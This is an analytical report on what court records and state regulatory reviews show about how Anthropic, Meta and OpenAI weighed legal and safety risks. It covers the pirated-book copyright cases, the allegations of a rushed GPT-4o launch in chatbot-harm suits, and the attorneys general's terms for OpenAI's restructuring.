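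In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic first pirated books and later bought them. In January or February 2021, around the time the company was founded, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded a set of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he took at least five million copies from LibGen, a pirate library. In July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from another.

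Alsup wrote that Anthropic had many places to buy books but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog". Alsup did not quote the rest of Amodei's message, so it is unclear from the order whether Amodei was comparing piracy with buying books or with negotiating licences.

Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", according to another exhibit. It kept the files anyway.

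In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, since another technology company soon did. Instead, Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on print books, many of them second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

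Anthropic handled the same problem twice under different conditions, which allows a rare comparison. In 2021 it was a new firm with no product. By 2024 it had paying customers and more to lose in court, and it chose the slower and more expensive method. Shortages of money and time may have driven the original piracy, which would explain the change. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic took the legal danger more seriously after authors began suing AI companies in 2023.

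Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. His account of Anthropic's motives carries less authority than these rulings. Only Anthropic had asked for judgment, so Alsup accepted the authors' version of the facts about the pirated copies. He noted that he would have had to read the evidence in Anthropic's favour if the authors had asked instead. Anthropic also accepted, for the purposes of that motion, that it had acted in bad faith, so the order is not a finding of bad faith.

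Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on the pirated copies could test whether it had infringed wilfully. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

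Ordinary statutory damages for 482,000 books range from about $360 million to $14.5 billion, and a finding of wilfulness would have raised the maximum to about $72 billion. Anthropic paid roughly four times the minimum. The higher maximum depended on what its staff had known, so the company had a strong reason to settle before a jury heard them testify.

### OpenAI's deleted books and 20 million chats

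The New York cases against OpenAI have so far revealed more about what the company wanted to withhold than about how it made decisions. Groups of authors and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and in 2025 the federal court in Manhattan began handling the suits together.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two training sets called Books1 and Books2 but did not explain where the books came from. Writers suing OpenAI alleged that the books came from the shadow library LibGen. OpenAI told the court that it had stopped training on the two sets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because it was not using them. Van der Sar notes that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted in lawsuits to using books from shadow libraries.

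The authors wanted to know whether OpenAI had deleted the files because it knew they were illegal, which would help prove wilfulness. OpenAI replied that its lawyers' messages about the deletion were privileged. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce them. She reasoned that OpenAI could not give "non-use" as its reason for the deletion and then claim that its reasons were privileged. She also found that most of the messages she had reviewed from a Slack channel once named "excise-libgen" contained no legal advice. OpenAI said it would appeal to the district judge, Sidney Stein.

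Wang decided only who could read the messages. The channel's name suggests that staff knew where the files came from and wanted to get rid of them, either to hide past infringement or to stop infringing. Even if they wanted to stop, the deletion is poor evidence that OpenAI gave up something valuable to reduce a risk, because it may have already stopped using the files and so lost almost nothing by deleting them.

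The fight over chat logs got far more publicity. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and that duty ended in September. The news publishers also wanted a large sample of conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered 20 million, but then proposed to search them and hand over only those related to the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% were irrelevant. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

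These logs record what users and ChatGPT wrote to each other, so they contain nothing about how executives weighed risks. A safety researcher could learn a lot from them about how often conversations turn dangerous, but the publishers' lawyers hold them under a protective order in a copyright case.

In the suits against Meta, OpenAI also avoided explaining how it had acquired its books. In August 2026 three publishers in those suits subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their torrenting software, hoping to prove that Meta could have turned uploading off. The publishers offered to drop their demands for documents if the two companies described what they had done. Both refused, Van der Sar reports, and Hixson sided with the companies because an expert could test the software directly.

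### Money figures in the record

The arguments about damages and markets also brought out some financial details, none of them audited.

| Amount | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | Book licences that Meta considered buying | Internal discussion, described by Chhabria |
| $2 billion to $3 billion | Meta's expected revenue from generative AI in 2025 | Meta's estimate, in the authors' exhibits |
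| $460 billion to $1.4 trillion | The same over ten years | The same estimate |
| Over $1 billion | Anthropic's annual revenue from Claude | An exhibit cited by Alsup |
| "Many millions" | Anthropic's purchases of print books | Alsup's order |

The $100 million under discussion for licensing was about 0.02% of the low end of Meta's ten-year forecast. The difficulty and delay of finding thousands of rights-holders therefore seems a better explanation for abandoning the talks than price alone. The comparison is loose because the amount was not final and no one had quoted Meta a price for all the books it wanted.

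Alsup also listed alternatives to books that Anthropic could have paid for, such as staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples, and electricity for more training. He wrote that Anthropic had become convinced books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. Neither judge's account of the facts includes a figure for safety spending.

### From legal risk to safety risk

Meta's record shows that staff named a hazard and took the question to the chief executive, and that the company went ahead after the safer option proved slow. The suits over GPT-4o still lack such evidence. Meta's decision may suggest, but does not prove, that the company would also go ahead if its testers asked for another month.

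The copyright suits are some evidence of how labs treat safety, because the same people are in charge and face the same pressure to keep up with rivals. But the risk in these suits was liability to rights-holders, which can usually be settled with money. Judge Chhabria pointed out that a company that loses on fair use will often just have to pay for a licence. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and stayed in business. An executive could reasonably risk owing money and still refuse to take risks with a model that might help someone make a weapon.

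The law was also unsettled. Alsup treated Anthropic's pirate library as a separate use that nothing excused, while Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as lawful because they were a step towards training. The rulings differed partly because Anthropic had kept books it never meant to train on, but the judges also disagreed about the law. Staff who expected to win in court were not necessarily indifferent to harm.

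Another difference is that researchers, engineers, lawyers and partnership negotiators made the decisions about books, while decisions about testing involve a safety team. An executive who overrules that team may be breaking a promise in the company's safety framework. Meta and Anthropic had made no comparable promise about where their books came from.

Even within copyright, Meta and Anthropic accepted the risk of copying books in private but worked to avoid reproducing them in public, where the authors would have had a much stronger case. Meta trained Llama not to repeat its sources, and its own expert could not get more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books out of any model. Anthropic put filters around Claude, and the authors suing it did not allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy.

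The piracy also doesn't help distinguish careful labs from careless ones. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all used shadow libraries, and if nearly every lab did, careful labs were about as likely to do it as careless ones. The piracy is better evidence about the industry as a whole, since three quite different companies took the same legal risk.

Temporary steps became permanent in these cases, and the same might happen with safety decisions. Meta downloaded LibGen as a test, intending to buy licences if the books proved useful, but having the test copies made the licences seem unnecessary. Anthropic kept its pirated files even after it became less keen to train on them. A lab that relaxed a safeguard for a trial release could similarly leave it relaxed, because restoring it would mean giving up something the lab already had.

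Meta's safety testing records could show whether its managers were as willing to cut corners on safety as on copyright. Meta decided to use LibGen in spring 2023 and released Llama 2 that July, so the same managers were probably dealing with safety testing within weeks of the decision about books. But authors suing over copyright have no reason to ask for those records.

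## Chatbot harm lawsuits and the claim of rushed launches

Lawyers who sue over chatbot harm have good reason to ask for safety-testing records. Since 2024, bereaved families, injured users and state governments have filed dozens of these cases, most of them against OpenAI. Many plaintiffs claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market in May 2024. Part of that claim has decent support, but most of the public evidence for it traces to one newspaper article. No internal company document obtained through discovery in these suits appears to be in the public court files.

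### Why a hurried launch matters in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents sue OpenAI for product liability and negligence. A dozen California cases against the company apply these traditional legal theories to chatbots, a new technology, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

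Product liability covers defective designs and missing warnings. A plaintiff who alleges a defective design need not prove that the company was careless. California courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Weighing risks against benefits includes asking whether a safer design was feasible, and a plaintiff can argue that more testing would have led to one. A claim about missing warnings depends on what the company knew or could have known, so its test results are important evidence. In a negligence claim, a jury would directly consider whether a week of testing met the standard of reasonable care.

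A rushed launch can also matter for punitive damages. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. To get them from a company, a plaintiff must also tie the conduct to an officer, a director or a senior manager. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have a strong reason to allege that Altman personally overruled his safety staff, even before they have documents to prove it.

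Private plaintiffs must also prove that the defect or carelessness contributed to the harm. If longer testing would have covered only other risks, such as help with making weapons, a jury could agree that OpenAI rushed and still find for the company. State attorneys general mostly sue under consumer-protection laws, which forbid misleading customers. They can use short testing as evidence that OpenAI had no basis for calling ChatGPT safe, generally without proving that more testing would have saved any particular person.

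### From Character.AI to the states

| Suit | Filed | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Settled in January 2026, before trial |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | 26 August 2025 | Before trial, in a coordinated group since February 2026 |
| Seven suits against OpenAI in California | November 2025 | Before trial, in the same group |
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | 1 June 2026 | Pending in state court |
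| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia against OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | Pending in eight state courts |

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google and the start-up's two founders. PolitiFact reported that Character Technologies denied the allegations. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge rejected that argument at an early stage and let most of the claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard how the company had tested its product. Kentucky has since sued Character Technologies,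 and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

The seven suits filed in November 2025 concern seven ChatGPT users, four of whom died. A San Francisco judge combined them with Raine and four other suits in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported combining the suits, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself. A related suit on behalf of the son's estate is also going ahead, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

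When they asked for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected discovery to involve terabytes of data and depositions of numerous company witnesses. The judge's order of 3 February paused the cases until a trial judge took over. The two sides had to keep discussing disputed responses, but during the pause nobody could ask a court to force OpenAI to produce documents such as a launch schedule. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law filed four more suits on 14 October and expects them to join the coordinated cases.

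Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings. Uthmeier also alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies.

The eight states that followed in October seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They accuse OpenAI of going from one release to the next without enough testing, and Iowa adds a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. The eight complaints are better treated as one source on testing, because the states share the same lawyers and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Newsroom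 America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The investigation that state attorneys general opened in June may yield more than these complaints contain. It extends to internal documents on the safety of minors, according to *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026).

### Tracing the claims about GPT-4o

Raine's lawyers give the fullest account of the launch. Readers can compare most of their claims about testing with the July 2024 Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted.

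| Claim in the Raine complaint | Traceable source | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman learned that Google would unveil a model on 14 May and moved the launch to 13 May | None given | Allegation, though Google's conference did open on 14 May |
| OpenAI had planned to launch later in 2024 | None given | Allegation |
| Months of planned testing shrank to a week | "Reports", apparently the Post's | Anonymous press sources for the week; allegation for the months |
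| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time | None given | Allegation; the Post reported complaints from employees and a date set by "OpenAI's leaders" |
| Staff planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe | The Post | One anonymous press source |
| The preparedness team admitted that testing was "squeezed" | The Post | An anonymous team representative, who also called the week sufficient |
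| William Saunders, a former engineer, saw "rushed and not very solid" safety work | A podcast interview quoted in the Post | Public statement by a named witness, not under oath, who left three months before the launch |

The claim that testing lasted a single week is the best supported in the table, because the Post's critical sources and the representative who defended the tests agreed on it. The article does not mention Google's event, months of planned tests or a decision by Altman to overrule anyone. Those claims could still be true, and Raine's lawyers may have sources they have not named. But the argument that the short test reflected a trade-off between money and safety depends on those claims.

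The Post's article also contains much that helps OpenAI. The representative said he had realised in April that time would be tight and had gone to company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and had human evaluators on standby in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Employees expected the model to pass. The representative was defending his own team's work, and no one outside OpenAI can check the fallback plan, but it is some evidence against the claim that managers ignored the danger.

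He also conceded that he had to warn the internal group that reviews test results that it would have little time to study them. He said the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

The lawsuits state some of the evidence more firmly than the original reporting did. The remark about the launch party came from one of three "people familiar with the matter". Raine's lawyers attribute it to "an OpenAI employee" who "revealed" it, and in the Carrier complaint, which Tech Justice Law published, the employee "admitted" it. Raine's lawyers also put "vaunted new preparedness protocol" in quotation marks as something employees reported, but the phrase was the Post's own. They write that the launch triggered an exodus of safety researchers, starting with Sutskever, but according to the Post, he had been absent from the company since Altman's return in November 2023.

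Journalists then used the lawsuits and the article to support each other. Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened* describes the Raines' claims and adds that "a separate report seemingly corroborates" them. That report concerns the rushed testing and the early party invitations, so it is the story the lawyers had apparently used. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* cites the November 2025 complaints for the single week and the Google date, under a heading about a launch that "OpenAI Admits It Got Wrong". A reader who found all of these could easily count a newspaper investigation, several lawsuits and an admission as separate evidence, although they all rest on one set of anonymous interviews.

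Newer complaints also borrow from Musk's lawsuit. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) presents the one-week claim without the words "according to reports". It adds Sutskever's remark about a "consistent pattern of lying" and Murati's about Altman "creating chaos". Neither remark is about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Florida's complaint quotes a 2017 note about whether to "just flip to a for-profit", according to PPC Land. The note appears to be from Brockman's journal.

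Other evidence may follow. On the day he filed the Raines' suit in August 2025, their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, wrote that the family expected to show a jury that OpenAI's own safety team had objected to the release and that Sutskever had quit over it, Gizmodo reported. This was an advocate's description of evidence he had yet to present.

### What OpenAI's own account adds

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's main account of the testing, came out almost three months after the launch. It describes more than 100 outside testers probing the model for flaws between early March and late June 2024, and OpenAI's staff running preparedness tests "throughout" its development, with a final sweep before launch. This account and the story of a single week could both be accurate if the squeezed week was the final sweep. The outside testing is less reassuring than its length suggests,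 because it continued for about six weeks after the launch and concentrated on voice features. Two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, did their assessments after OpenAI had released the text version.

The subject of the tests matters more than their length. The preparedness tests covered hacking, biological, nuclear and other weapons, political persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. None of them covered how ChatGPT would treat a distressed teenager over several months. If the Post's article describes only those tests, as it seems to, another month of them might not have helped Adam Raine. So even if OpenAI did rush the launch, there is a serious gap in the argument that rushing led to the harm in these cases.

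The outside testers did cover self-harm, among many other subjects. During early testing OpenAI also noticed users who seemed to be forming a bond with the model, one of whom wrote, "This is our last day together." The company described such cases as apparently benign and said it intended to study emotional reliance further. This passage may help the plaintiffs more than the dispute about the launch week, since it shows that OpenAI had seen a possible sign of the hazard they allege. The card does not give a date for the observation. If OpenAI's staff noticed it before 13 May, the company launched with a risk it had spotted but not measured, but if it came from the voice testing in June, it is weak evidence about the decision to launch.

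Raine's lawyers rely on the GPT-5 system card from August 2025. By their account, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. They infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts. That inference goes too far, because most of the outside testers held longer conversations with the model, although OpenAI may have based its scored tests on single messages. The 73.5% result appeared 15 months after GPT-4o's launch. It suggests that a better test was possible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had one in May 2024 and skipped it to save time.

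OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Insurance Journal, its lawyers said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. According to Gizmodo, they also argued that he had broken the terms of use, which require parental permission for minors and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal law that largely protects online platforms from suits over what others post.

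OpenAI stated in its answer that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before its release, as reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. If so, that testing was probably separate from the compressed preparedness tests, and neither the Post nor the Raines' lawyers say how long it took. The results would be OpenAI's best reply to the claim that it launched GPT-4o without examining it properly.

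So far the two sides have fought in public mainly over Adam's messages. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said it had filed the transcripts of his chats under seal and that the family had quoted them selectively. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. The public could therefore learn a great deal about Adam's state of mind before it learns anything about the meeting that set the launch date.

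### Did OpenAI weaken its rules on self-harm?

This allegation is easier to check than the one about testing because OpenAI published the rules. Raine's lawyers compare three versions: a set of guidelines from 2022 and two later editions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

| Version | What the rules required, as the complaint quotes them | The lawyers' interpretation |
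|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | A ban on any discussion of suicide |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, urge them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped the ban to keep users engaged |
| 12 February 2025 | Take "extra care in risky situations", do not encourage or enable self-harm, and never quit the conversation | OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content |

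The 2022 wording is narrower than the lawyers suggest. A user who writes that life feels meaningless is not obviously asking for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers also write that the May 2024 rules required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. The rules therefore probably changed from requiring a blunt refusal to requiring the model to decline to help with self-harm but keep talking to the person.

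OpenAI did make that change five days before the launch, but the text doesn't show why. People who answer crisis lines also try to keep a distressed caller talking, so OpenAI might have written the same sentence purely out of concern for users' welfare or because it wanted them to stay longer. The lawyers say OpenAI had come to see refusals as bad for engagement, but they quote no document in which anyone at the company says so.

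The instruction never to leave a conversation was riskier for a chatbot than for a trained listener, because a chatbot's safety training may weaken as the conversation grows. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". The complaint does not establish whether OpenAI found this problem in its shortened tests before launch or in the months that followed. Only a discovery before launch would be evidence that the company knowingly accepted the risk in order to launch early. A later discovery would raise the question of why it kept the model on the market.

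The lawyers have a better argument about priorities in the February 2025 rules. By their account, OpenAI still listed copyrighted material among the things ChatGPT must not produce, but moved self-harm to a section on topics to handle with care. They say ChatGPT would simply refuse to supply the text of a book, and they cite a hearing transcript from the New York copyright cases on how OpenAI trains its models to stop. OpenAI clearly could build firm refusals where it wanted them. But refusing to talk to someone who is suicidal might hurt them in a way that refusing to print song lyrics would not, so the difference doesn't prove that the company cared more about publishers than about its users.

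The claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to maximise engagement rests mostly on the product's features, such as memory that was on by default, human-like expressions of sympathy and frequent flattery. The eight states make much the same argument. Raine's lawyers add that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after the February change. One user's history isn't enough to separate the effect of the new rules from that of his worsening condition.

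The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission was about an update OpenAI released in late April 2025 and soon withdrew. Adam died two weeks before that update, so the admission is evidence about how OpenAI tuned its models in general, not about the version he used. The complaint doesn't quote an internal target for time spent in ChatGPT or an experiment in which OpenAI chose a more engaging version over a safer one, either of which would be much stronger evidence.

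### Three reasons for a short test

The plaintiffs favour competition with Google as the explanation, which would explain the exact day of the launch. Another possible explanation is revenue. Raine's lawyers have sued ten unnamed investors, who they say pressed OpenAI to launch early for financial or competitive reasons. The lawyers say they will add the names when they learn them, so they probably had no document identifying such an investor when they filed. OpenAI may also have kept the test short because it was confident in the model. Its staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and they had an earlier version in reserve.

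These reasons could easily have worked together, since managers who expect a model to pass will give in to a deadline more readily. But each would leave different evidence in OpenAI's records.

| Main reason | What the internal records should contain |
|---|---|
| Competition | A launch date that moved soon after OpenAI learned Google's plans, and messages about getting ahead of the conference |
| Revenue | Sales or subscriber forecasts prepared for the decision, or pressure from investors over the date |
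| Confidence | A plan for about a week of tests written before the date moved, with results from earlier versions to justify it |

The cost of the tests does not seem to have been the obstacle. OpenAI paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to have evaluators ready as soon as the model was, so that testing would take less time. If the shorter test was a worse one, the company still traded test quality for speed.

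The fallback plan would be the most revealing document. If it defined alarming results in advance, OpenAI had a real way to choose caution without missing its launch date. If it didn't, managers under pressure could have decided that no result was alarming enough to switch to the earlier version. The plan would also show whether anyone had tested that version in long conversations about self-harm. If nobody had, switching to it might not have protected a user like Adam.

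OpenAI's later testing offers a rough check on whether Google's conference caused a one-off rush. After GPT-4o, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Post that the company had committed to allocating more time for testing. If the rush had been a one-off, later tests should have been longer. Less than a year later, however, testers told the Financial Times that they had only days to examine new models. That makes a one-off rush a less likely explanation, and leaves either lasting commercial pressure or a lasting belief at OpenAI that a few days are enough.

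## State attorney-general reviews of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of Delaware and California to let its October 2025 restructuring go ahead, which gave them some influence over who could stop future launches. Before agreeing, they secured a rule that OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions.

### Why two states had a say

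A charity has no owners to sue its directors for selling its assets too cheaply, so state attorneys general do that job. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Because OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, Attorney General Kathy Jennings was acting on behalf of everyone, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

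California has authority over OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI operates there. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI, cites a state law that makes him responsible for supervising charitable assets. The law covers charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. Bonta's critics and OpenAI disagreed about how far this authority went. A coalition of nonprofits had argued that OpenAI could not rely on the internal affairs doctrine, under which a company's home state governs its internal workings. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) referred to the doctrine's "purported inapplicability". Bonta and OpenAI eventually agreed to define the directors' duties by Delaware law and to take disputes to a court in San Francisco.

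Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has had the same occasion to examine its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Both offices can demand documents without first suing. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. Bonta's investigation lasted a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Both offices needed financial information from OpenAI and its advisers to judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price. Neither has published that information, and both states' public-records laws exempt investigative files.

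### From the first plan to the final terms

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed having a public benefit corporation run its business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares this plan with the earlier structure and the eventual outcome. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, wrote the statement with lawyers from two advocacy groups. They opposed the restructuring, so their comparison is a critics' interpretation.

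| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full management control | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' caps | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

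On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI was also defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, and former employees had publicly opposed the plan in April, so the attorneys general were probably not the only reason.

Negotiations continued for almost six months. In September, after several users had died, Jennings and Bonta wrote to OpenAI that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", according to Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. Charity regulators usually examine how an organisation uses its assets, but here they used the same authority to examine ChatGPT's risks to teenagers. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep working to reduce those risks. OpenAI also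 had a financial reason to reach a deal, since half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring.

The December plan is better evidence of OpenAI's own preferences than the final terms are. OpenAI's managers were willing to end the nonprofit's control over the business, apparently to make the company easier to invest in. This was a trade-off between money and oversight, but it doesn't show that any model would have been tested less, since OpenAI might have kept a safety committee inside the business. Delaware's summary says the committee will stay with the nonprofit "and not be moved to the PBC" (the public benefit corporation), which suggests that someone had considered moving it.

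The nonprofit's stake also grew during the talks, from a reported $30 billion in January 2025 to $130 billion in October. Much of the increase came from the company's rising valuation. At October's valuation of $500 billion, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth about $45 billion to $95 billion, so the final terms were roughly $35 billion to $85 billion better for the nonprofit. The nonprofit still lost its right to profits above the caps, and nobody outside the negotiations can say what that right was worth.

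### The terms

Jennings issued a statement of no objection to the restructuring, and Bonta agreed in a 28-clause memorandum not to object, but neither state approved it. The two states' terms are very similar, although only California's include a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

Under clauses 2 and 7 of the memorandum, the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or to create other shares that can vote for directors. These powers depend on a special class of shares, Class N, which the nonprofit's board can choose to give up.

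The nonprofit shares the power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain notes that other shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit holds 26%, investors holding about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote to remove a director they considered too cautious.

Clause 8 requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", without the usual balancing against shareholders' interests. The company's certificate of incorporation contains this rule. The memorandum specifies that the rule covers everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but otherwise leaves "safety and security issues" undefined. Directors may therefore consider revenue when setting a launch date or the computing budget for safety research if they treat the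 decision as a business question, but not if they treat it as a safety question.

Clauses 9 to 11 set out the powers of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board that oversees OpenAI's safety practices in developing and releasing models. A contract with the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions that affect safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information that directors regularly get.

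The states preserved these powers, which the committee already had. The parties agreed that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and they traced its role to a document that the nonprofit's board signed in September 2024 and that OpenAI has not published.

Other clauses let the states monitor OpenAI. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. It must also pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review such a change. OpenAI does not have to notify the state before it releases a model.

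The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. The memorandum sets no fines, but either side can take a dispute to court. This gives some protection to people who own no shares, because Jennings and Bonta could sue if they learned that the nonprofit's directors had neglected safety for commercial reasons.

### What the safety rule implies

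Jennings's stated aims included preventing the company's financial interests from diluting OpenAI's safety mission. She and Bonta therefore treated a conflict between the two as a real possibility, but that doesn't mean they had found a decision in which OpenAI had put money ahead of safety. A charity regulator would probably have wanted a rule like clause 8 even from a company with a spotless record, so the rule is very weak evidence of what OpenAI had done before.

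The memorandum is not a finding of fact either. Bonta's office said it was relying solely on information that OpenAI had provided and asserted was accurate, and that it knew of no facts to the contrary. His promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out nothing material. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to be truthful, but outsiders cannot check what it told him.

The committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's thresholds allow it. The regulators' lawyers more likely spelled out this power to close a loophole than because the regulators distrusted the thresholds. They introduced it with the words "for the avoidance of doubt".

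Clause 8 will also be hard to enforce. The nonprofit will receive extra shares under its warrant if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the committee a reason to favour speed. The clause forbids committee members to consider that gain, but it could influence them without their admitting or noticing it. Hedley and the lawyers asked the states to require written records, made at the time, of how the committee reached its important decisions. Such records would be excellent evidence of how OpenAI weighs money against safety, but the memorandum does not require them.

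### Objections and replies

Some critics wanted the states to go much further. In a petition posted by the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition of nonprofits asked Bonta to have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent charities. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

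In October 2024, Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, estimated that the premium buyers usually pay for a controlling stake would be $30 billion or more for OpenAI, The Markup (2025) reported. After the deal, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the outcome a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction only about two weeks before Bonta's office signed, but by then the reviews had been going on for more than a year.

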